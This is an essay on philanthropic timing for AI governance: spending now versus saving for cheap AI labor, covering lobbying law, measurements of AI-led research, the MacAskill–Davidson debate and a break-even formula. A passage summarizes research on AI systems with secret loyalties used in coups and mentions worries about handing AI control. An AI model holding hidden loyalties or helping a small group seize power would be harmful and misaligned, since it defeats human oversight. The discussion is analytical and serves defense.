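# Spending on AI governance now or saving for cheap AI labor: which policy and norm-setting opportunities expire

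## What the donor has to decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company rules and public expectations that shape how people build and use AI. Governments and companies write most of the rules, and donors pay many of the people who propose them, debate them and check compliance. A donor who wants AI to go well can fund that work today, or invest the money and spend it later, when AI systems may do much of the same work for much less money.

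Waiting is a serious option because of automated research labor, meaning AI systems that do research and analysis in place of paid people, at a falling price. If that price keeps falling while the donor's investments grow, a dollar saved will buy far more analysis than a dollar spent now. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson, makes the case for holding most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems doing AI research make AI progress much faster. But analysis is only part of what a governance donor buys. Donors also pay to influence decisions made at particular times, such as a legislature's vote on a bill, and cheap analysis bought two years later can't affect that vote.

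The donor has to compare leverage at different dates. Leverage means how much one dollar changes the chance or quality of an outcome. If $1 million of advocacy raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 32%, the leverage is two percentage points per million dollars. Saving is a mistake for any opportunity whose leverage falls faster than the money grows.

### What governance money buys

Money spent on AI governance mostly buys people's time. A think tank pays researchers to work out what a rule should require, and lawyers to draft text that a legislator can introduce. Lobbyists take the text to committee staff, answer objections and find out which clause an undecided legislator cannot accept. Technical standards are written by committees that meet for years, and members without a company to fund them need someone else to pay for their seats. Campaign groups run polls, buy advertising and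 organize volunteers. Around elections, donors give to candidates or to committees that advertise for and against them.

Under US law, the vehicle that holds the money determines which of these things it can pay for. A charity, or 501(c)(3) organization, may do research, public education and limited lobbying, but may not campaign in elections, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. By default the tax agency, the IRS, weighs the facts of each case to decide whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but most charities can opt for fixed dollar limits instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the limit at 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its purposes, with the rate falling in steps to 5% and a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $10 million may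 spend $650,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $170 million may spend $1 million. A private foundation, by contrast, owes an excise tax on any lobbying expenditure, under a Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces. An advocacy group, or 501(c)(4) organization, may lobby without limit. It may also campaign so long as campaigning is not its primary activity, although the IRS warns that it may owe tax on the political spending. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Hard money goes directly to a candidate, under a cap. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* puts that cap at $3,500 per election for an individual donor, with a separate limit of $44,300 a year for gifts to a national party committee. The primary and general election count separately, so the candidate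 limit is $7,000 per cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) notes.

These rules affect timing as well as compliance. A donor who puts money into a private foundation to let it grow can't later spend it directly on lobbying. With hard money, a donor who doesn't give a candidate the $7,000 allowed in the 2026 cycle can't carry that allowance over to 2028, and investment returns don't raise the limit.

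Nonprofits working on AI safety spend roughly $1 billion a year. Rough estimates made before Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public suggest that donors could eventually give between $40 billion and $100 billion, most of it in Anthropic stock. Good projects cannot absorb that much money quickly. Doubling the annual rate of giving might cut the value of an extra dollar by about half, an effect called crowding. Large donors as a group will therefore have to save some of their money, and they need to decide which projects to fund first.

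### Four kinds of opportunity

Opportunities to pass legislation are the obvious candidates to expire. A bill usually needs a policy window, a limited time when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians have reason to act. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, a sponsor loses an election, or another law addresses the same issue.

Technical standards set out in detail how engineers should test, measure or document a system. Lawmakers often refer to these standards instead of writing the details into a statute, so the people on the drafting committee have a good deal of influence over what the law requires in practice. Once a standard is published, reopening it is slow.

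Company rules are the commitments that AI developers adopt for themselves. The most important are safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Outsiders may find it easier to influence a framework before a company has built its products and habits around it. But a company can drop a voluntary rule at short notice, so an early success may not last.

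Public opinion includes what people believe about AI and how much attention they give it, which political scientists call salience. A campaign that reaches people first has an advantage if they form lasting views early. But if their views change with each new product or accident, money spent this year may have little effect on opinion by the next election.

### Gone, dearer, or back in another form

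When advocates warn that an opportunity is closing, they may mean quite different things, and a donor should respond to each differently.

Some opportunities disappear completely. A public consultation on a draft rule has a deadline, and an excellent comment that arrives a week late has no effect. Money the donor saves past the deadline can't influence that consultation, even if it has grown fiftyfold.

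More commonly, the opportunity becomes more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending $1 million on a state bill today raises its chance of passing by two percentage points, and that in two years, against organized industry opposition, the same increase will cost $5 million. A donor whose money triples in that time loses by waiting, while one whose money grows tenfold can buy twice the increase. The donor therefore has to compare the rise in price with the return on the savings. Even a donor with the tenfold return loses something by waiting, because a law that passes two years later governs nothing in the meantime.

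Opportunities also often return in another form. A bill that dies in one session may reappear in the next with new sponsors and different text. After a serious accident, legislators who had refused to consider licensing might insist on it. The donor who waited can still act, but on a different proposal, which could be worse than the original or much better.

People tend to describe an opportunity as expiring or recurring depending on which suits them. An organization raising funds this quarter has reason to say that its opportunity will never return, and a donor with a large unspent portfolio has reason to believe that opportunities always recur. Both claims need evidence about the particular bill, committee or company.

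### How much research AI already does

The best measurements at the end of 2026 come from inside one company, Anthropic, and concern research on AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, covers how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

For the first of these, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works without humans. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" as a shift in who makes the consequential decisions,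 such as which direction the research should take. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at its numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

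On this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. The company considers this figure conservative because it classified work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally.

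A Claude model graded Claude's contribution here, which is a reason to distrust the exact level. The increase since February is harder to dismiss, because a grader that overrated Claude's contribution would presumably have overrated it in February too.

An outside assessment followed in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the first estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic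 redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the opening notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

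Even so, a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in effective research labor, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration, so algorithms must account for all the extra speed. If growth in compute contributes *c* and growth in algorithms contributes *a*, total progress is *c* + *a*. To double the total with *c* fixed, *a* has to rise to 2*a* + *c*, which is three times its old value if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Labor is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, and a two- to threefold speed-up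 takes four to nine times the labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close, but Cotra's figure is a rough calculation and theirs is self-reported.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman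 researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their fuller model, conditioned on the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had assigned under 4% to a speed-up this large by November 2026. Its builders therefore have good reason to update, but donors also have reason not to rely heavily on the model's new dates. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest single influence on their change of mind. Their forecast and Cotra's calculation therefore do not independently confirm METR's estimate, and both would weaken if the redacted evidence turned out to support a smaller effect.

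### Why "before AI labor is available" is a matter of degree

The Anthropic figures suggest a gradual shift from human to AI labor rather than a switch on a single date. AI already contributes to nearly all of the company's research, leads about a quarter of it and completes none of it alone. A donor can buy AI analysis today, but how much of a given task it can finish without help will change, as will the price.

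The share of the work that people must still do limits the savings. Suppose a project costs $1 million in staff time. If AI can do 90% of it for almost nothing and people do the rest, the cost falls to about $100,000. If people must still do half, the cost never falls below $500,000, however cheap AI becomes. In governance, that half might be work that depends on a lobbyist's standing with a committee chair or an expert's seat in a standards group.

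The measurements from Anthropic also don't carry over directly to a donor's situation. Its staff work with internal models that outsiders may not be able to buy until later. Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers, which policy memos and negotiations rarely have. AI could transform machine-learning research in 2027 while people still do much of the policy work for some time after.

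For each opportunity, the donor needs to know what share of the work AI could do by the time it closes, and at what cost. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the wait is short, and a donor who saves would miss only the opportunities that close within a year or so. But rules would also have to be in force sooner to constrain the systems that companies build with AI labor. A donor who saves because powerful AI is close still has to ask which laws, standards and company rules should already exist when it arrives.

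## The arguments for saving and for spending

Philanthropists disagreed over whether to give now or later long before they considered AI. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, noticed that people accept some forms of waiting and dislike others. A student who spends four years at university before trying to do good is investing in a larger impact later. A foundation that pays out little more than the legal minimum of 5% of its endowment each year is assuming that the rest will do at least as much good in future. Both seem like common sense, yet people feel uneasy about a philanthropist who invests her income to give it away later.

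MacAskill took the question up again in July 2026, in his conversation with Davidson. Replies came within weeks, some of them scathing.

### The case for waiting

The argument starts from investment returns. According to Forethought's summary, a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously can plausibly expect to multiply her money 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. (Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

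Large returns are useful only if money still matters once AI outperforms people. Some donors assume it won't, so they treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, as a deadline for spending. MacAskill and Davidson disagree because they expect a dollar to buy the most during the intelligence explosion.

The difficulty of hiring explains much of that expectation. An organization whose budget suddenly grows tenfold can't do ten times as much work, because it has to find, train and manage new staff. Once AI systems can fully replace those staff, its work can grow about as fast as its budget. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when thinking has become cheap but large institutions have not yet adjusted. Donors who adapt quickly would then get far more than usual for their money.

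Most of their examples of what to buy are research in biodefense, information security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), and neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics and social choice theory. Delaying such research until AI can do it more cheaply loses little, unless the danger it addresses arrives first. A better way to detect a new virus is useful whichever party controls Congress. Governance donors might find a few similar purchases. MacAskill and Davidson worry about a world in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor who had money then could pay for regulators to have advice as good as that of the companies they oversee.

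MacAskill would still give something now. He estimates that good opportunities today could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by Carol N (2026), reports that in one of his drafts a large donor gives about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

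Those percentages differ much more in what they spend early than in what they leave for later. Suppose a donor has $10 billion in investments that grow tenfold by the end of 2029. If she gives 5% at the start, she pays out $500 million and has $95 billion left for later. If she gives 40%, the middle of Manifund's range, she pays out $4 billion and has $60 billion left. The second plan spends eight times as much early and 37% less late. It could easily be better, unless good early projects run out well before $4 billion or good later ones are still plentiful at $95 billion.

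The tenfold return is open to question, because it requires the money to roughly double every year from July 2026 to the end of 2029. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) generally assumes 5% a year after inflation, and at that rate the money would grow by less than a fifth over the same period. A commenter, OscarD, answered that 50–100% a year seemed reasonable, given how hedge funds that specialize in AI have performed. As a rough check, he said that if AI, robotics and chips grow from about 3% of the world's capital today to most of it over a decade, an investor in those industries makes about thirty times her money. But that is only about 40% a year, and existing shareholders would earn less, because part of the sector's growth would come from new investment, which dilutes their holdings.

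Dickens replied that everyone can see which funds did well, so prices should already reflect that success, and that stocks with three to five very good years have tended to lag the market afterwards. He accepts that AI stocks may still be a good investment. But a donor who expects them to double every year needs a reason other than past returns to think other investors are still underestimating AI.

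Even if their average return is ordinary, AI shares are attractive for this purpose because they should do best if AI progress is fast, which is when the donor wants the money. If progress stalls, she loses part of her fortune but has more time to use what remains.

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and there are good reasons to agree. Someone with $50,000 to give can find an excellent project that needs it more easily than someone with $5 billion can find enough of them. Small donors also have less access to the best investments; OscarD notes that the specialized funds are hard to get into unless you are very wealthy. Another reason, specific to governance, is that many people can afford to give a candidate the maximum in hard money.

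Saving for a long time also gives donors time to change their values or decide to keep the money. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways to guard against this, such as irrevocably giving the funds to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, October 2026), a follow-up by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, explains in more detail why wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving. The legal form matters for governance donors, because money given irrevocably to a US private foundation is permanently subject to limits on lobbying and campaigning.

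### Everyone else's money

Manifund concedes the high returns on saving. Its main objection is that most future donors to AI causes already have their wealth in AI, so when the saver's investments grow tenfold, theirs will too. Many of these donors hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, have promised to donate, and had not been able to sell when the post appeared.

In the post's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding in the area. If she waits until the money grows to $10 billion, other donors will be giving $1 trillion a year, and she'll supply about 1%. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the total, waiting makes her about fifty times less effective.

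The tenfold return doesn't affect that loss, because it multiplies her money and everyone else's equally. The whole loss comes from new donors, whose giving Manifund estimates at $100 billion a year even before their shares grow, compared with $2 billion today. The argument therefore depends on how much those people will give, how soon, and to what.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July 2026, includes two informed guesses about how fast that money will be spent. Alexander Berger, who runs the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic hold perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. He finds it plausible that they will spend about 10% a year, or $40 billion, but warns that both numbers are highly uncertain. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out that in earlier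 waves of new wealth, giving stayed at around 1% or 1.5% a year, which on $400 billion would be $4–6 billion.

Reich blames the slow pace mostly on the vehicles that wealth advisers recommend. A donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity, gives the donor her full tax deduction at once and has no deadline for passing the money on. Private foundations have to pay out only 5% a year. Berger answers that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replies that nobody publishes figures for individual funds, so the average may include many accounts left untouched for a lifetime.

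These figures also cover every cause, from malaria to universities. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, where nonprofits now spend roughly $1 billion a year. The field would grow by about half at Reich's rate and fivefold at Berger's. If half of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would grow about twentyfold. Manifund's fiftyfold increase is hard to reach from either figure, though a fivefold increase would still be a strong reason to hurry.

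The urgency of spending now depends on whether AI labor relieves the shortage of capable organizations, which causes much of today's crowding. If AI systems can do those organizations' work, as MacAskill and Davidson expect, a field with five times the funding may have five times as many good things to spend it on. This seems quite possible for research but much less likely for lobbying, because the Senate will still have 100 members with no more time than they have now, and better-funded groups will be competing for their attention.

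Crowding will also depend on the kind of money. Foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to political campaigns, so the billions they receive will crowd research and public education first. Campaign money will come from people who kept their shares in their own names, and nobody knows how many of them will want to spend it on campaigns. Funding gaps in charitable work may therefore close sooner than those in campaigns.

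In the comments on its post, Manifund repeated that philanthropic giving would grow much more than even very good investments. A reader doubted that anyone could reliably pick such investments, and said that anyone who could should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

Berger concludes that donors with cash on hand should probably spend faster, because they can fill gaps today that may be gone once other donors arrive. Coefficient Giving is trying to do this itself. The advice would be stronger if most large donors agreed with MacAskill and saved. Today's opportunities would then go unfunded while donors held a huge sum for the intelligence explosion, and any one donor would do better to spend.

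This reasoning does not depend on a policy opportunity expiring. A donor who expected many new malaria donors would have the same reason to buy nets early. It supports early governance spending only where the incoming money would later fund the same work, and do so in time for the work to matter.

### Who will still be in charge

Manifund's objection about human influence applies more directly to governance. MacAskill and Davidson want to spend when AI can fully replace human labor, and they discuss letting an aligned AI run the foundation. To Manifund, waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over. Manifund argues that donors should use current AI now, while people still have some power, because it can already do many useful tasks.

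The objection assumes that legislators will lose power once AI does nearly all the analysis in Washington. But elected legislators might still cast the votes, and in that world a donor with cheap analysis could do very well. Davidson himself has written about how legislators might lose real power. His 2025 paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, as summarized in Forethought's *Our research*, describes how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need anyone's consent. The paper recommends that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Those protections have to be in place before a leader can do without human soldiers, so donors can't wait until afterwards to fund them.

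MacAskill had already conceded the general point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always leave the problems of that period to future AI systems, partly because some windows of opportunity close early. For example, companies and countries may agree to share control of powerful AI while each of them fears losing the race, but refuse once one of them is clearly ahead.

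Manifund gives elections as an example of an opportunity that expires on a known date. It expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US election and probably a lot more on 2028, and thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders in government during the intelligence explosion. The total is little evidence of what one more dollar would achieve, and if anything it suggests that the field is crowded. But money saved until after an election can't influence it. Voters have now chosen the Congress that will sit through 2027 and 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, the federal officials who first have to deal with it are already in office or about to take office.

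Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". A comment under Carol N's post quotes him arguing that by the time the savings have grown, either humanity will have lost and the money will be useless, or things will be going well, funding will be abundant, and the highest-leverage opportunities will be gone. He also objects that investing in AI, if it has any effect, speeds up the problem the donor is trying to solve.

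Mowshowitz's two cases leave out the period in between, when AI is transforming the world and nobody knows how it will turn out. MacAskill wants to spend during that period, so his plan depends heavily on how long it lasts. In four months a foundation would barely have approved its first grants, but in five years a donor could work through two congressional elections with far better tools than she has today. Mowshowitz's claim covers more than policy opportunities. He argues that leverage in general runs out, which could be true even if legislatures stayed open to influence throughout.

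Carol N traces the disagreement to a difference about what is at stake. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so steering toward the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the value of the future be the chance of survival times the average quality of surviving futures, measured as a percentage of the best possible one. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and average quality is 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value (1% of 10%), while raising average quality by one point adds 0.8 (80% of 1%), eight times as much. If average quality were 90%, the two improvements would be worth nearly the same.

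A donor who accepts the first set of numbers has more reason to save, because she may see more clearly how to improve the long-run future once the intelligence explosion has begun. But she still needs humanity to survive that long. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that anyone who hopes to improve the future also has to consider the chance of avoiding a takeover, and that both may change with AI's arrival date. Some governance spending is also needed early even though its main benefit is a better future. For example, a law that stops a small group from seizing power with AI protects the quality of the future more than it prevents extinction.

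If AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need charity, which is a reason to give sooner. Reich raises this possibility, and MacAskill and Davidson also consider it. The argument is stronger for poverty relief than for AI governance, because a rich world would still have to decide who controls its AI systems.

### What takes years on any budget

Giving money now also creates better places to give later. An organization needs time to work out what to do, learn whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of its staff and outsiders. Manifund doubts that a larger budget speeds this up much. It also thinks funders learn by giving, since they can look back at early grants and repeat what worked. In its view, people who go quickly from small gifts to huge ones don't do it very well. It names the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic case of someone who has tried,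 but offers no evidence about how her grants turned out.

MacAskill largely agrees about new organizations. He sorts giving into what a donor would have funded anyway, investment for later, and spending now that makes it possible to give more, and better, when it matters. He says the last will often look best. Manifund answers that most ordinary grants do this too, because an organization funded for its current work is also getting ready to grow. Much of the gap between 5% and 30–50% may be due to how many of today's grants each would count as this third kind of giving.

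Reich, a former board member of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says new donors want to be highly effective, to spend all their money in their lifetimes, and to avoid employing many people, but can usually have only two of these. The Gates Foundation meant to keep its staff small and now employs one or two thousand people. Coefficient Giving has about 180 staff, more than Berger would have predicted ten years ago. MacAskill and Davidson are in effect predicting that AI labor will let a donor have all three. If they're wrong, a foundation that has saved until 2029 will have to hire a thousand people during an intelligence explosion.

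For governance work, these lead times make the real deadline earlier. If a group needs three years to earn committee staff's trust and Congress will write a law in 2029, the group's founding grant has to come by 2026. Nothing visible happens when that date passes, so the donor may believe until 2029 that the opportunity is still open. Lead times matter outside policy too. Denkenberger, a commenter on Manifund's post, wants crops tested under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and pilot factories built well before AGI, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches. But lead time alone doesn't make an opportunity expire. A group that takes three years to build is no worse off starting in 2029 unless some decision will be made before 2032.

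MacAskill raises the most serious doubt about the plan to save. He worries that the argument might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on serial learning in the real world, meaning lessons that have to come one after another and that no amount of thinking can speed up. Governance requires many such lessons. To find out whether a reporting law works, a legislature has to pass it, companies have to file reports, an agency has to read them, and something has to go wrong so that people can see whether the reports gave any warning. A million AI researchers might predict the result, but they couldn't observe it before the first filing date. A donor who funds an imperfect state law in 2027 could know by 2029 which of its clauses companies evade. If nobody passed the law, a donor who saved couldn't buy that knowledge in 2029, even with a larger budget.

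### Models of when to spend

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared an hour of work done long before a danger with an hour done shortly before it. People working later can see the problem clearly, whereas early workers may work on a version that never arises. Ord thought early work could still be worth more if it increased the number of people working on the problem, improved their skills, or set the direction of a field before it became hard to change. Much governance work sets direction, such as writing a first draft that later laws copy. But Ord was comparing human labor at different dates, and cheap AI labor arriving partway through would change the comparison, most of all for early work meant to train more people.

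*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend their money. Users enter their beliefs about when AGI will arrive, how fast investments grow, how hard the safety problem is and how quickly extra spending loses value. In the model, money buys research and influence, and the model searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well. The paper tentatively concludes that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Spread evenly over three and a half years, Manifund's 30–50% comes to about 9–14% a year, which is inside that range. MacAskill's 5% comes to about 1.4% a year, well below it, but he expects higher returns than most people did in 2022 and expects money to keep its value after AGI arrives, both of which favor saving.

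Dickens built a simpler model in May 2026 to decide how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. He assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. Early gifts can compound, while late gifts can draw on better information. He doesn't know which matters more, so he wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year; if he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money on each schedule, giving 15% of his starting wealth a year for the first five years (half of 20% plus half of 10%) and 5% a year for the next five.

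The same rule works for any beliefs about when the singularity will come. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that it comes in year *t*, the share to give in year *T* is the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over every year *t* from *T* onward. A donor certain that the singularity is two years away would give half her money in each of the two years. With a median of seven years, Dickens gets about 20% in the first year and less in each later one, and he advises recalculating before each gift.

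The model appears to strongly support spending, but it assumes that all the money should be spent before the intelligence explosion. MacAskill disputes this, and someone who believes that money will matter most during the explosion has no reason to finish spending before it. Dickens also leaves out investment returns, which favor saving, and growth in other people's giving, which favors spending sooner. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, said that this growth weighs heavily in his own decisions.

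Neither of the two numerical models accounts for when policy decisions are made, which is the larger gap for a governance donor. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder accumulates influence over time, and Dickens treats each year's opportunities as alike. In both, a dollar does about as much good the week after a legislature votes as it did the week before. A donor can still use the models to set a rough annual budget if she is willing to exceed it in years when an important bill comes up and underspend in years when none does.

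## Comparing a dollar now with a dollar later

A donor can't use a yearly spending rate to decide whether to pay for work on a particular bill today or invest the dollar and pay for similar work later. The formula below combines the investment return, the price of AI and the chance of missing the opportunity into one number. It is an illustration built from first principles with invented inputs, meant only to show which beliefs matter most.

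### A break-even rule

Take a piece of governance work that costs $1 today. Whether it pays to wait depends on five quantities:

- *R* is how many times over the saved dollar grows.
- *q* is the leverage of the same finished work later, relative to today. If there is a 60% chance that the opportunity will be gone, and otherwise nothing changes, *q* is 0.4.
- *s* is the share of the work, measured by today's cost, that AI will be able to do.
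- *c* is how many times cheaper AI makes that share.
- *h* is the later price of the human share, relative to today.

Assume that tasks come in fixed proportions, so that each bill needs a certain amount of analysis and a certain number of meetings, and more of one can't make up for less of the other. The tasks AI can do cost *s* today and will cost *s*/*c* later. The human tasks cost 1 − *s* today and will cost (1 − *s*)*h*. The donor will have *R* dollars to spend on work at this new total price, and each piece will achieve *q* times what it would today. A saved dollar therefore achieves *G* times as much as a dollar spent now, where

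*G* = *R* × *q* ÷ (*s*/*c* + (1 − *s*)*h*)

The donor should save if *G* is above 1 and spend now if it is below.

The same change is easily counted twice. An increase in lobbyists' fees belongs in *h*, while a meeting that achieves less because legislators have become harder to persuade belongs in *q*. The share *s* must also reflect current costs. An organization that already drafts its memos with AI has made part of the saving, so most of its remaining budget goes to people, and its *s* is lower than that of a group that still does everything by hand.

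### Three cases

In each of these cases AI can do half the work (*s* = 0.5) and makes that half 100 times cheaper (*c* = 100). The figure of 100 is only a round number, but similar ones appear in forecasts. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) uses a questionnaire in which respondents judge a maximum speed-up of about 100 times for cognitive research tasks and 25 times for physical ones, both taken from optimistic scenarios. Those figures are for speed, and prices may change differently, but replacing 100 with 25 raises the later cost of the work only from 50.5 cents to 52 cents.

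If a donor's money grows tenfold while human labor costs the same as today, the work costs 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 dollars, so *G* is 10*q* ÷ 0.505, or 19.8*q*. Saving is better unless *q* is below about 5%. Few opportunities are that perishable, but a consultation with a fixed deadline and no successor is one example.

Most of that advantage comes from the market return, which multiplies each dollar by ten, while cheap AI doubles what a dollar buys. If investments instead return 5% a year, as Dickens assumes, *R* is about 1.16 after three years and *G* is 2.3*q*. The donor should then spend now if she expects later work to achieve less than 44% of what it would today.

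Suppose that rival and allied money also grows tenfold, and that influence depends on a donor's share of the total. Her ten dollars later buy the same share as one dollar today, so *R* is effectively 1. *G* falls to 1.98*q*, and she should save only if *q* is above about 50%. More generally, the effective *R* in such a contest is the growth of her money divided by the growth of the total. In Manifund's example, her money grows tenfold while the field's annual funding grows 500-fold, so the effective *R* is one-fiftieth and *G* is about 0.04*q*. Saving would then be better only if work achieved at least 25 times as much later as it does now.

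Even 1.98*q* is a favorable estimate for saving, because it applies only if cheap AI helps her more than it helps the others. If every group's costs fall equally, her share of the work doesn't change and *G* equals *q*.

In the last case, human attention also becomes five times as expensive. The later work costs 0.005 + 2.5 = 2.505 dollars, so with *R* still at 1, *G* is 0.4*q*. If the later opportunity is as good as today's, a saved dollar would achieve what 40 cents achieves now, and the donor should spend now. Waiting would be better only if later work were at least two and a half times as effective, as it might be after a serious accident.

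This third result requires a price rise beyond what rivals' money explains. If lobbyists become expensive only because rival donors are bidding for them, the effective *R* already includes that effect. Counting the price rise separately makes sense if, for example, AI companies have hired the best-connected people in Washington and the donor's side has to pay more than its opponents for those who are left. Even then, saving can still be better. With a real tenfold return, no contest over shares, and a fivefold rise in *h*, *G* is about 4*q*, so saving wins if *q* is above 25%.

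There are reasons to expect *h* to rise. In slides for his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones argues that the tasks machines can't do become the scarce ones and earn high returns. His example is radiologists, who have grown in number and earn more since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training them. Cook and Corlouer's model allows the price of influence over AI to rise to as much as fifty times its 2015 level, although Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of the inputs.

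### Which money competes with which

Dividing by everyone's growth assumes that a dollar's value depends only on how much else is spent in the same period. That suits elections better than research, because research accumulates. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total people will have spent on the problem by the time they need the answer.

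If ten times as much money will go into a 2030 bill as into a 2027 bill, an extra dollar on the later bill achieves a tenth as much. The donor can account for this in the formula by lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 and leaving *R* at 10, or by lowering *R* from 10 to 1 and leaving *q* at 1. Either way, *G* is 1.98. If she makes both adjustments, *G* falls to 0.198 and she wrongly concludes that she should spend now.

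In Cotton-Barratt's model, though, *x* includes money that arrives after hers. If she pays for research on the 2030 bill in 2027, later donors will still add to *x* before the vote and reduce the value of her contribution. They can't do this if she funds work on the 2027 bill, because their money will arrive too late. So a forecast of huge future funding is a strong reason to fund work on decisions that come soon, but a much weaker reason to start early on decisions that come late.

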